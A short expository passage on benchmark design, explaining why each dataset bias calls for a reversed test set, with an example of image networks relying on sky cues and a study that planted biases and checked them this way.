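A benchmark would need a second test set for every bias it includes, with the biased pattern reversed. If every palace in a collection stands under a clear sky, test pictures from the same collection will have clear skies too, and a network that looks only at the sky will pass. Dunn and colleagues used a reversed set of this kind to check the biases they had planted.
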